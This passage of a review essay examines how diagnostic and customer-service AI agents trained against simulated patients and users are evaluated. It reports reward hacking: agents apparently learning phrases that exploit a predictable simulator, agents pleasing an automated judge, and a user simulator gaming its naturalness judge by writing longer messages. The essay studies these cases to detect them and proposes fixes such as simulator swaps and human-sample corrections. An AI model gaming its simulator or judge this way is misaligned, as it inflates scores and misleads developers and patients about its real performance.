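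The patients were probably easier to interview than the clinic's average patient. They had one main complaint, spoke English as their primary language and had a computer at home, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises one.

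The study appeared on October 8, 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases.

The ratings of AMIE's conversations allow a rough comparison between actors and patients. Physicians rated the clinic transcripts more highly than physicians had rated AMIE's conversations with actors, and Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results with actors carry over to real clinics. But the clinic study used a newer model, which could also explain the higher ratings. Patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had, even though the patients talked to the newer model.

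The difference was clearest for trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest, and they consistently rated it lower on these questions than the actors did. Actors and language models have no private information of their own at stake when they play a patient. A real patient who doubts that a chat is confidential may leave out how much they drink or whom they have slept with, but a simulated patient will do that only if someone has written it into the persona.

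## Whether agents learn to exploit the simulator

An agent's score rises in training whether it gets better at interviewing people or only learns to exploit the simulator. Telling the two apart requires a comparison.

### A test for exploitation

Let *J*(agent, simulator) be the agent's expected score when a given simulator plays the patients. The test requires measuring *J* before and after training, each time with both the simulator used in training and an unfamiliar one. Both simulators should play the same cases, which should be new to the agent.

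exploitation gap = [*J*(after, training simulator) − *J*(before, training simulator)] − [*J*(after, unfamiliar simulator) − *J*(before, unfamiliar simulator)]

Suppose training raises an agent's score from 60% to 80% with the training simulator, but only from 55% to 57% with an unfamiliar one. The gain is 18 points smaller with the unfamiliar simulator, so most of the improvement depends on the training simulator. The clearest sign of exploitation is a score that keeps rising with the training simulator while it stalls or falls with others.

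Subtracting the scores from before training corrects for the unfamiliar simulator being harder. It also removes the effect of leakage that helps every agent equally, because such leakage raises the scores before training too. Memorised cases don't affect the gap, since an agent can recognise a case regardless of which simulator plays the patient.

The test fails to detect exploitation if both simulators share the trait that the agent exploits. If two patient models always give exact dates, an agent that relies on exact dates will improve with both of them, and the gap will be zero. Only a comparison with people would reveal the problem.

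### Three routes to exploitation

An agent can learn to exploit the simulator most directly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent can learn to use a pattern in the simulator's replies even if no one has noticed that pattern.

Developers can produce the same effect by hand when they rewrite an agent's instructions, rerun a public benchmark and keep whatever raises the score. Some of that gain is luck. If 20 equally good prompts each had a true accuracy of 60%, and their scores on 200 cases were independent, the best would score about 66% on average. Scores on the same cases tend to be correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller. Testing on new cases would remove the gain from luck, but any gain that came from how the patient model tends to respond would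 remain until someone changed that model.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, still performed well on SDBench's newest cases, but the Gatekeeper also answered its requests in those cases, so the result can't show whether the developers had tuned MAI-DxO to the Gatekeeper.

A model can pick up a trained agent's habits from examples in its prompt. The Google study *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a diagnostic agent on simulated patients, then gave the untrained model five of the highest-scoring training conversations as examples in its prompt. The untrained model's score for taking a complete history rose from 0.40 to 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the trained agent, so the examples alone produced about half of the gain. Its diagnoses did not improve. The study doesn't show that any of these habits were exploits, but an exploit could spread in the same way.

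The third route to exploitation needs no training or tuning. During an interview, a capable agent might notice that the patient remembers every dose and never gets tired, and switch to a long list of narrow questions. This is conjecture, and such behavior would be hard to detect because a good doctor also asks more detailed questions of a patient with a good memory.

The table separates habits that patient models have shown from evidence that agents have learned to use them.

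| Habit of the patient model | How an agent could use it | Evidence of the habit | Evidence that agents learn to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Rely on exact dates, doses and drug names | Common when the persona includes no memory problems | None, so conjecture |
| Literal answers | Ask a series of narrow questions and trust each reply | Models stay closer to the question than people playing patients do | None, so conjecture |
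| Textbook wording | Match the patient's phrases to descriptions of diseases | Some patients in Zuo and colleagues' study used technical terms | None, so conjecture |
| Endless patience | Ask about every possible symptom | Patient models keep answering until the test ends | Some, from ResidencyRL |

The evidence about patience comes from a remark by Liévin and colleagues about their scoring. Without a penalty for long conversations, their agent went through symptoms exhaustively instead of choosing questions to test a hypothesis. They therefore added a penalty that rose from 0.1 points at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40, where a perfect score was 3. They don't give results for an agent trained without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, this is how an agent would behave if there were no penalty for asking questions, and a real patient would probably give up before the list ended.

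### An agent that got worse with a new customer

The clearest demonstration of exploitation comes from outside medicine. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for tasks such as handling shop orders and travel bookings. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database. A program scores the agent by comparing the database with the correct final version, so the agent can't raise its score just by sounding convincing to a judge.

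To study exploitation, Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from the same starting model, Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, so the first customer was highly predictable and the second varied its replies much more. The researchers tested both agents at intervals on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. Neither agent had trained with GPT-4.1.

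The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher scores in training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, it improved at first and then got worse. On the shop tasks, its score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout.

The agent with the more varied customer scored lower in training. But its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving and eventually passed the other agent's, so choosing between the two by training score would have meant picking the worse agent.

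A harder simulated patient would lower an agent's scores from the start. Even if GPT-4.1 is harder, that wouldn't explain why the agent's scores with it first rose and then fell as training continued.

How the agent did this is less certain. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they publish no conversations that show it. The agent may instead have become worse at handling replies it rarely met in training. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving an untrained agent the phrases that the trained one came to favour. If the phrases raised its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with GPT-4.1, the trained agent had probably learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3.2.

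The experiment compares only two agents, and Zeng and colleagues don't report repeating either training run. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the fall shows that the agent's skill didn't carry over to a new simulator. The agent is therefore likely to have trouble with people too, but the experiment didn't test this.

The same problem limits what the paper's main result can show. The best LOGIGEN agent completed 79.5% of tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in training and in both measurements, so the 38.8-point gain is only the first of the two figures needed to calculate the exploitation gap. Much of the gain is probably real, because the agent trained at the higher temperature, which held up well in the smaller experiment.

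Diagnostic agents may have an even stronger incentive to exploit a simulator than customer-service agents do, because a simulated patient often withholds a decisive fact until the agent asks the right question, whereas a customer wants the agent to know what they are asking for. A phrase that gets the patient model to reveal more would therefore help the agent across many cases.

### Google's agent in unfamiliar tests

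No clinical study appears to have published diverging curves like those Zeng and colleagues found. The best available evidence is from ResidencyRL, which tested an agent before and after training in several settings.

The agent started as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also simulated its patients. Another Gemini model wrote the cases and scored the conversations. Training drew on 57,453 scenarios, including 5,000 in which the patient withheld an important fact and 2,583 with difficult or unsafe situations, such as a patient playing down the signs of a heart attack. After talking to the patient, the agent submitted its diagnoses, a treatment plan and clinical notes. The plan counted for a third of the main score and the diagnoses for two-ninths. The rest covered communication, history-taking, notes and conversational style.

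The table shows diagnostic results before and after training. The first two rows give the share of encounters in which the list of diagnoses scored at least 4 out of 5, and the other rows give the share of correct diagnoses. The CRAFT-MD benchmark presents the same cases both as interviews and as complete written descriptions.

| Test | Patient | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
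| New ordinary cases | Training simulator | 86.4% | 88.4% | 2.0 |
| New difficult cases | Training simulator | 81.0% | 88.0% | 7.0 |
| AgentClinic, exam cases | Different simulator | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.2 |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | Different simulator | 53.5% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| CRAFT-MD, interview | Different simulator | 58.1% | 62.8% | 4.7 |
| CRAFT-MD, written case | None | 81.3% | 84.5% | 3.2 |

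The agent's gains are about the same size with other simulators as with its training patients. They should be much smaller if the agent had mainly learned to exploit those patients, so this is evidence against large-scale exploitation. However, the cases and scoring differ between tests, so the exact gap can't be read from the rows.

Liévin and colleagues report that none of the gains on AgentClinic or CRAFT-MD was statistically significant. On AgentClinic's exam cases, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about ten. An agent whose skill only partly carried over could easily have produced the same figures. The patients in these tests had a different design from the training patients, but if a Gemini model played them too, they may have answered in some of the same ways.

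The agent improved by 3.2 points on the written cases in CRAFT-MD, where it had no patient to question, so that gain can't come from exploiting one. Its gain in interviews was only 1.5 points larger. Much of the improvement may therefore come from how the agent interprets the facts or writes its answer, with a smaller share from how it questions patients.

On AgentClinic's hospital cases, the trained agent's conversations averaged 15.8 turns, up from 11.2 before training. Longer interviews may well be better, since the untrained model often stopped too early. But AgentClinic's simulated patients tolerate long questioning as readily as those used in training, so if the agent benefited from that tolerance, it would do so in both tests.

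The agent also did well with cancer patients, although it had never trained on cancer cases. Across 300 cases written by specialists, it beat the untrained model in 42.9% and lost in 18.6%. Its skills therefore carried over to new diseases, but this test can't show whether they also carry over to new patients, because the simulator had the same basic design as in training.

### The right question always works

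A published training conversation shows how the rules for simulated patients might shape an agent's habits. The patient, Wendi, is 33 and has swollen lips. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling. Her instructions forbid her to mention the drug unless the doctor specifically asks for its name or class, and general questions about her medical history are not enough.

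The agent asks the simulated patient whether she takes anything for blood pressure, then asks for the drug's exact name. She answers, "It is lisinopril", and the agent makes the right diagnosis. A doctor should ask these questions too, but in this scenario the right question is certain to get the right answer, while many real patients can't name their pills. An agent that always got a name would have little reason to learn to ask the patient to fetch the box.

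ResidencyRL varies its simulated patients. Those with little medical knowledge, for example, may speak of "the little white heart pill". The simulator also checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of error, including being too cooperative. These measures should make it harder for an agent to succeed with a single fixed routine, though Liévin and colleagues didn't train a second agent without them for comparison.

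Agents may also wrongly learn from the difficult patients that persistence eventually works. At the mildest level, these patients stop hiding information after one direct question. At the hardest, they keep up the deception for several turns and give way only to persistent, sympathetic questioning. A real person who is hiding drug use might close the chat instead.

Cancer specialists who reviewed 100 of the conversations noticed that the trained agent often asked several questions in one message, which could cause trouble with real patients. The simulator is instructed to answer only the first, which should discourage this. One possible explanation is that the scoring model gave credit for covering a topic even when the patient never answered that question. The length penalty would also favour putting more questions into each turn. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but both would mean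 that the agent was responding to the scoring rules more than to the patient.

### Learning to please the judge

An agent can exploit the judge as well as the simulated patient, and ResidencyRL contains some evidence of this. Physicians compared 97 pairs of conversations without knowing which agent was which, and preferred the trained agent in 85 (87.6%). An automated judge scored the same cases on a five-point scale. It rated the trained agent higher by a median of 0.61 points when the physicians preferred that agent, and by 0.31 points when they didn't.

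Liévin and colleagues think the judge probably favours the trained agent because it was optimised against similar automated scores. The group that physicians didn't prefer has only 12 pairs, so the 0.31 is imprecise. The direction is what one would expect if the agent had learned some things that score well with an automated judge but not with a doctor.

The physicians' preference shows that most of the agent's improvement didn't come just from learning what the judge scores highly. It is weaker evidence that the agent didn't exploit the simulated patient. The physicians read conversations with another simulated patient based on Gemini, and their preference was strongest on how completely the agent gathered information, where they favored it in 90.7% of pairs. A patient model that answers 25 questions without complaint produces a transcript with an excellent history, but a reader can't tell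 from it whether a person in pain would have answered the last ten.

Liévin and colleagues reasonably take the consistent gains across tests as evidence against "pure reward hacking". But their training curves cover only about 100 steps, and they acknowledge that these don't show what longer training would do. Zeng and colleagues' agent was still improving with the unfamiliar customer at 600 steps. Steps in the two projects aren't equivalent, but an agent can pass the test early in training and fail it later.

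### One small model in three roles

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller project, used separate copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the doctor, the patient and the judge. The judge scored every turn for qualities such as safety, reasoning and empathy, and also scored the final diagnosis. Training used 100,000 simulated consultations of up to ten turns.

This arrangement seems likely to encourage exploitation, because the agent, its patients and its judge all start with the same tendencies. The judge's rankings were also a weak guide to quality. On 40 cases, their correlation with two physicians' rankings was about 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

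The agent nevertheless improved on MAQuE, the benchmark in which patients reveal at most three relevant facts per turn. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, although the share of relevant facts it uncovered rose only slightly, from 33.5% to 38.5%. Its empathy score more than doubled, from 43.2 to 93.8. Lai and colleagues had rewarded empathy directly, and a language model also judged it on MAQuE, so some of that increase could come from the agent learning a style that such judges score highly. That isn't the whole explanation, because five people without medical training also ranked the agent first for empathy in a comparison with four other models.

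The 11-point gain in accuracy suggests that the agent learned something useful beyond its training patients. Calculating the exploitation gap would also require matching scores with the training patients. The physicians' ratings don't help here because they compare the trained agent with other companies' models, not with the untrained Qwen3-8B.

Lai and colleagues also report that the agent's average score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against written criteria, kept rising as simulated patients were added, from 25.1 with none to 36.3 with 100,000. It is unclear whether the whole curve describes reinforcement learning, which limits how reassuring this rise on an outside test can be. The scores given for 10,000 patients are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a version that had only learned to imitate example conversations.

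The agent stores exchanges that earned high rewards and retrieves two similar ones when deciding what to say next, which could spread an exploit quickly. If an odd phrase once made the patient model reveal its script, the agent could retrieve that phrase and reuse it with other patients. Physicians who reviewed about 30 retrieved exchanges judged 84% of them clinically helpful and none harmful. That gives no sign of an exploit, but the physicians were judging whether the advice made medical sense. They could have missed a sensible question that works far better on a language model than on a person.

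A low score on an unfamiliar test doesn't prove that an agent learned to exploit its simulator. DoctorAgent-RL, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on medical conversations, scored 50% on MAQuE in Lai and colleagues' comparison, about the same as the untrained Qwen3-8B. Its training may not have carried over to MAQuE, or it may have started from a lower score. Without a result from before its training, we can't tell which explanation is right.

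A small model passed a KlinikeBench case despite sending garbled messages, because the simulated patient tolerated them. A real patient would have asked what the model meant or stopped replying. But one conversation can't show that training taught the model to rely on this tolerance. Fang and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence for or against exploitation, because the benefit of reinforcement learning in them was uncertain.

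### Making exploitation harder

Raising the temperature is the only remedy here that researchers have tested directly against exploitation, and it worked in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. It is also easy to implement, but it mainly varies a simulator's wording. A patient model at a high temperature may describe a headache in twenty ways and still report exactly when it began every time. An agent that could no longer rely on a particular phrase could therefore still exploit the patient's unusually precise recall.

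Zeng and colleagues suggest using several different models as simulators, a range of personas, and simulated users who make mistakes or interrupt, but they haven't tested these ideas. Using several models should help with behaviors specific to one model, such as GPT-3.5's tendency to repeat the doctor's question. It would help less with behaviors that most language models share, including responding patiently and answering whatever the agent asks.

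Training with patients who withhold information addresses one of those shared habits. In ResidencyRL, the agent's diagnoses improved more on the difficult cases than on the ordinary ones, and the share of difficult cases in which it failed to ask a critical question fell from 65.5% to 43.5%. But the patients in this test followed the same rules for withholding information as those in training. Liévin and colleagues also didn't train an agent without difficult patients, so the gain may have come from the training as a whole.

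Such training may not help people who are reluctant to talk. People hold back for many reasons, and a rule that releases a fact after the right question captures few of them. Adding realistic habits can also make a simulation worse. It made Zhou and colleagues' simulated customer less accurate at predicting results with people, so an agent trained with that customer might have practised for the wrong conversations.

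Developers can also penalize each habit they notice, though this does nothing about the habits they miss. ResidencyRL's penalty for long conversations makes the simulated patient's endless patience less useful to the agent. A patient model that simulated boredom by ending the chat would do the same more naturally. Conversations in ResidencyRL grew from a median of 18 turns to 23 during training, and the agent kept running up against the 30-turn limit. However, a limit that is too strict would teach the agent to stop before it had the facts.

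Developers could also stop training when the agent's score with a second, unfamiliar simulator stops rising. For the shop tasks in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, that would have meant keeping the low-temperature agent from around step 600 or 700. But developers who use the second simulator this way are selecting the agent partly for how well it does with that simulator, so they need a third simulator or, better, people for a fair final score.

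## How to test and correct for the simulator's influence

A developer can check fairly cheaply whether an agent would get the same result with a different patient model. In this check, called a simulator swap, the developer replaces the model that plays the patient, keeps the agents, cases, disclosure rule and judge the same, and compares the agents' scores and ranking. Checking whether the result would hold with people playing the patients costs more, but the developer can learn a lot from a small human sample if the simulator makes the right kind of errors.

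### Swapping the patient model

When AgentClinic changed which model played the patient, GPT-4 diagnosed most accurately with itself in that role, and Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model may have an advantage when it plays both roles. Mohamed and colleagues found no such advantage beyond a single case in MedRoundsQA, where GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 31% of 100 cases with itself as the patient, 30% with DeepSeek-Chat and 29% with Claude.

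Both swaps used one agent, so they can't show whether a different patient model would change which agent ranks first. Fang and colleagues tested this with eight agents on 50 KlinikeBench tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent passed with each of the four patient models that Fang and colleagues discuss. GPT-5.4-mini is the benchmark's usual patient model.

| Agent | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
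|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 28% | 30% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20% | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8% | 10% | 14% | 16% |

The agents' ranking stayed broadly the same across the four patient models, but the leader changed. GPT-6 Astra came first with the usual patient, while with each of the other three, the two Opus models tied for first. Each task is worth two points, so these leads were only one to three tasks. Fang and colleagues also tested seven more patient models, and across all eleven, four different agents led or tied for the lead. GPT-6 Astra led alone only with the usual patient. The benchmark can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but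 50 tasks are too few to show which strong agent is best.

Four of the agents also played the patient, and the full results show no consistent advantage when one model plays both roles. Grok 4.7 passed 34% of tasks with itself as the patient and averaged 29% with the other ten patient models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with itself, passing 10% against an average of 17% with the others. The other two agents' pass rates hardly differed.

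Swapping the model that plays the patient can change how difficult the patient is as well as how the patient phrases things. *MedDialBench* (2026) gave four models the same instructions for playing a very uncooperative patient and checked for nine planned behaviours, such as hiding night sweats at first. Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. An agent would probably score higher with GPT-5.1 as this patient, because GPT-5.1 played someone only mildly reserved. The check used only two cases, but it shows why testers who swap models should also measure how well each one followed its script.

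### Swapping the judge

Developers can isolate the effect of changing the judge more easily than the effect of changing the patient model, because a new judge can score the same transcripts. A new patient model requires new conversations, so some of the difference in scores may be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues rescored the eight agents' transcripts with three other judges. The judge decides only whether the agent asked about each must-ask topic, so the rest of the score couldn't change. GPT-6 Astra stayed first or tied for first with two of the judges. With the third, Gemini 3.5 Flash, its pass rate fell from 30% to 20%, and Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead with 24%. Rerunning the original judge also changed some scores by up to four points, although its temperature was zero, which should make its answers nearly repeatable.

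People have to check the judges' accuracy, because swapping judges only shows whether they agree with one another. For MedRoundsQA, Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians label 300 dialogues. They used 100 to finalize the judge's instructions, then tested the judge on the other 200. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict on the diagnosis in 88% to 90% of those 200. If the instructions could still change during testing, developers could keep adjusting them until the judge matched those particular physicians.

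### Separating the case, the simulator and chance

When KlinikeBench swapped the patient model, the eight agents passed an average of 19% of tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and between 23% and 26% with each of the other ten models. This gap may not mean that GPT-5.4-mini is an unusually hard patient, because some agents scored much higher with it in another experiment. Fang and colleagues also ran five of these agents in their experiment on turn limits, apparently with the same tasks, patient, judge and default limit. Claude Opus 5 passed 34% of tasks in that run, compared with 24% in the swap experiment, and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 20% instead of 8%.

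The five agents passed an average of 24.8% of tasks in one run and 20.4% in the other, compared with about 25% with the ten alternative patients. GPT-5.4-mini may therefore be no harder a patient than the rest, and the low scores in the swap experiment may have been due to chance. Fang and colleagues say the changes in rank could also reflect chance, since they ran each agent only once with each new patient.

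To tell these causes apart, researchers can run the same agent several times on every combination of case and patient model. Differences between runs of the same combination are due to chance. If average scores are higher with one patient model than with another, by more than chance would produce, the simulator is the cause. Differences between cases that persist whichever model plays the patient come from the cases themselves. Repeated runs also reveal mixed effects, such as a patient model that gives away the answer in one case.

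Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 cases, never solves 20, and solves the other 40 half the time. Its average is 60%. The variance of a single result is 0.24, of which 0.14 comes from differences between cases and 0.10 from chance. The standard error of the average, a measure of how far it typically falls from the agent's true score, is

√(0.14 ÷ cases + 0.10 ÷ (cases × runs))

With 100 cases, this is 4.9 points for one run and 3.9 for ten. More runs could not bring it below 3.7, because the 100 cases may be easier or harder than others the developer could have chosen.

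Reruns help much more in a swap, because both patient models play the same cases and the differences between cases cancel out. If the two models are equally difficult, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(2 × 0.10 ÷ (cases × runs)), or 4.5 points with one run and 1.4 with ten. A six-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference with one run and strong evidence with ten.

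### When the simulators are all wrong together

Suppose an agent scores 79%, 80% and 81% with three patient models, with enough reruns to rule out chance, and 62% with people. The three simulated scores are within two points of each other, but all are at least 17 points too high. Perhaps all three models play patients who remember every date. Adding a fourth model with the same habit would make the inflated score look more certain without correcting it.

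Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error simulators share, using opinion surveys instead of medical conversations. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with existing survey results. He split each model's error into three parts:

error = shared by all models and the same in every country + shared by all models but different between countries + specific to one model

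The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Comparing their answers can reveal only the other 42%, because an error that shifts every answer equally doesn't change the differences between them.

About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. This made disagreement a better warning sign for those comparisons than for results from a single country, though still a limited one. Among comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were off by more than ten percentage points, and excluding the fifth with the most disagreement reduced this only to 54.8%.

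If the simulated patients inflated two diagnostic agents' scores equally, the inflation would cancel out and the comparison between the agents would remain accurate. Zerhoudi notes that researchers have to test whether a simulator's bias is similar enough across systems.

The usual ways of evaluating simulators may not detect a bias that favours one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested this by making a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of evaluation measures in the paper detected it.

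Human answers helped correct the models' estimates in Zerhoudi's study. He calculated the models' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the typical error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. As a check, he subtracted errors from unrelated questions instead, and the typical error rose to 24.6 points. The models disagreed by exactly the same amount throughout, even though the correction had made their estimates more accurate.

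### Correcting a score with a small human sample

A developer can correct a simulated score in the same spirit by testing the agent with both people and simulated patients on a small set of cases:

estimate = simulated average on many cases + average (human result − simulated result) on the paired cases

This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. The method combines a small sample of real results with easily obtained predictions for a large one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing body of work that applies it to AI evaluation, usually with a language model's verdicts as the predictions and human feedback as the real results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) concerns a similar correction for simulated surveys.

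Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated encounters. On 100 separate paired cases, it succeeds in 62% with people and 78% with simulated patients. The simulator therefore overstates success by 16 points on those cases, so the corrected estimate of the agent's success rate with people is 80 − 16, or 64%.

How precise this is depends on whether the agent fails on the same cases with people and with the simulator. The table shows two ways the 100 pairs could produce the same averages.

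| Result on the 100 paired cases | Simulator's errors track people's poorly | Simulator's errors track people's well |
|---|---|---|
| Success with both | 58 | 62 |
| Success only with the simulated patient | 20 | 16 |
| Success only with the person | 4 | 0 |
| Failure with both | 18 | 22 |
| Standard error of the corrected score | 4.8 points | 3.9 points |

In the first column, the difference between human and simulated results is −1 in 20 pairs, +1 in four and 0 in the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.24 − 0.16², or 0.2144. The 1,000 simulated encounters add a little uncertainty, with a variance of 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16. The standard error is √(0.2144 ÷ 100 + 0.16 ÷ 1,000), or about 4.8 percentage points.

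The 100 human results alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 1,000 simulated encounters have contributed almost nothing. Simulation reduces the amount of human testing needed only when the agent tends to fail on the same cases with the simulator as with people. In the second column, the simulator is just as biased, but every case the agent gets wrong with the simulator it also gets wrong with a person. The standard error falls to 3.9 points, and the developer would need about 157 human cases to get the same precision without simulation.

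Even with a million simulated encounters, the standard error in the second column would still be 3.7 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

A later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the simulated results get:

estimate = human average + *w* × (simulated average on the 1,000 cases − simulated average on the 100)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. In the example where the simulator tracks people's results poorly, the best weight is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 4.8 to 4.3 points. If the simulator's results were unrelated to people's, the best weight would be 0, and the simulator would neither improve nor worsen the estimate.

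The developer should choose the paired cases at random from the same pool as the 1,000, because especially difficult or interesting cases could have a different gap. Each agent needs its own pairs unless there is evidence that the gap is the same for all of them. If the developer then trains the agent with the simulator, the correction may no longer apply, since the agent may have learned to exploit the simulator.

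Pairing is simple with written cases, because a volunteer or an actor can work from the same script as the simulator. Real patients need simulated twins. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, built a twin for each participant from their demographics and their own description of their values. In one condition, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. A diagnostic test needs the second design, because the simulator is most likely to make mistakes when answering questions, and the first design skips that step. A twin would also need the patient's full medical history, since the simulator would have to make up anything missing.

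The correction estimates the gap between simulated patients and people for the specific agent and cases being tested. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a more common approach, "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that language models matched people in earlier studies and then use the models in place of people in a new one. This is cheaper but assumes that the match will hold in the new study.

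### Simulators trained on real conversations

If simulation helps only when the simulator tends to make errors where people do, a more humanlike simulator might need fewer human participants to correct its results. Some researchers train a model on the user's side of real conversations instead of instructing an assistant to play the user. The best-known example, UserLM-8B, was trained to write users' messages using WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

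Such models sound natural but tend to wander off the task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, to do both. They first trained it on WildChat, then rewarded it in practice conversations for covering the points in its task, ending at the right time and sounding like a real user. A second, smaller model, trained to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones, rated how real it sounded.

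In early experiments, the simulator exploited that judge within 75 training steps, getting the highest possible score for naturalness by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the judge every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that such tricks would soon stop working.

A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as switching roles, and had user messages that at least one of three detectors classified as human-written. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user, kept to its task, but its messages passed as human-written only 10.2% of the time.

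That is a large improvement, but more than half of the conversations still failed. The standard is also too lenient for diagnosis, because a simulated patient could pass while leaving out a fifth of the case, which might include the fact that the headaches clear up at work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to imitate particular people. A language model compared each simulated reply with what the person had written and rated which was more likely to be genuine. The reward stopped rising once the simulated reply looked slightly more genuine than the real one, because early versions had learned to seem more human than actual humans. In a test, 360 people mistook the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time for chat messages and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. These results show only how plausible individual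 replies were.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a more practical test. They trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from WildChat to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

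Adding personas to the role-playing model helped in an automated test but didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger model. The assistants trained with role-playing models also did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired them with the WildChat simulator. This suggests that testing an assistant with a simulator that it wasn't trained with, and that was itself trained on real conversations, can reveal problems the assistant would have with people before they use it.

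It is unclear how much of this would carry over to diagnosis. The benefit was largest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and was not significant for maths or coding, where success depends mainly on finding the right answer. A diagnosis also has a right answer, but the agent has to get the facts from the patient first.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these simulators, UserLM-8B, in a diagnostic test. Before any interview begins, UserLM-8B writes several versions of each thing the patient could say. During the interview, a medical model chooses a suitable reply from this collection. The wording comes from a model trained on real users' messages and the facts come from a fixed record, so the simulated patient has less opportunity to wander or invent symptoms. But the collection can't contain a good answer to every question an agent might ask. Also,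 UserLM-8B was trained on general conversations with ChatGPT, and people who want help with an essay may write differently from people who are ill. Real conversations with health chatbots, like those Matos and colleagues analysed, would be a closer match.

### What a benchmark should report

Readers need to know what produced a simulated score to judge it. The table shows what a benchmark could publish with the invented score of 80%, assuming that the simulator's errors corresponded closely to people's.

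| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact model version, dates of the runs and temperature |
| Prompt | Full text, including every persona |
| Disclosure rule | What the patient says when the script has no answer, and how often this happened |
| Case source | Where the cases came from and which ones the designers removed |
| Swaps and reruns | Scores with at least two other patient models, with several runs of each |
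| Human comparison | 62% with people on 100 paired cases, for a corrected score of 64% with a standard error of 3.9 points |

The exact version of the model playing the patient matters because companies change the models behind a name. MedRoundsQA used DeepSeek-Chat as its patient, and DeepSeek's documentation says that name now refers to a newer model, so a researcher who repeated the test under the same name could get a different patient. Outside medicine, Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several simulated users.

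A summary of the disclosure rule can't replace the full prompt, because readers need the prompt to check whether the two match. Mohamed and colleagues chose their patient model by a rule that requires it to answer "no" about any symptom missing from the record, but their published prompt tells the patient to say "I am not sure about that." If the interviews followed the prompt, the simulated patients probably made fewer false denials than the rule implies.

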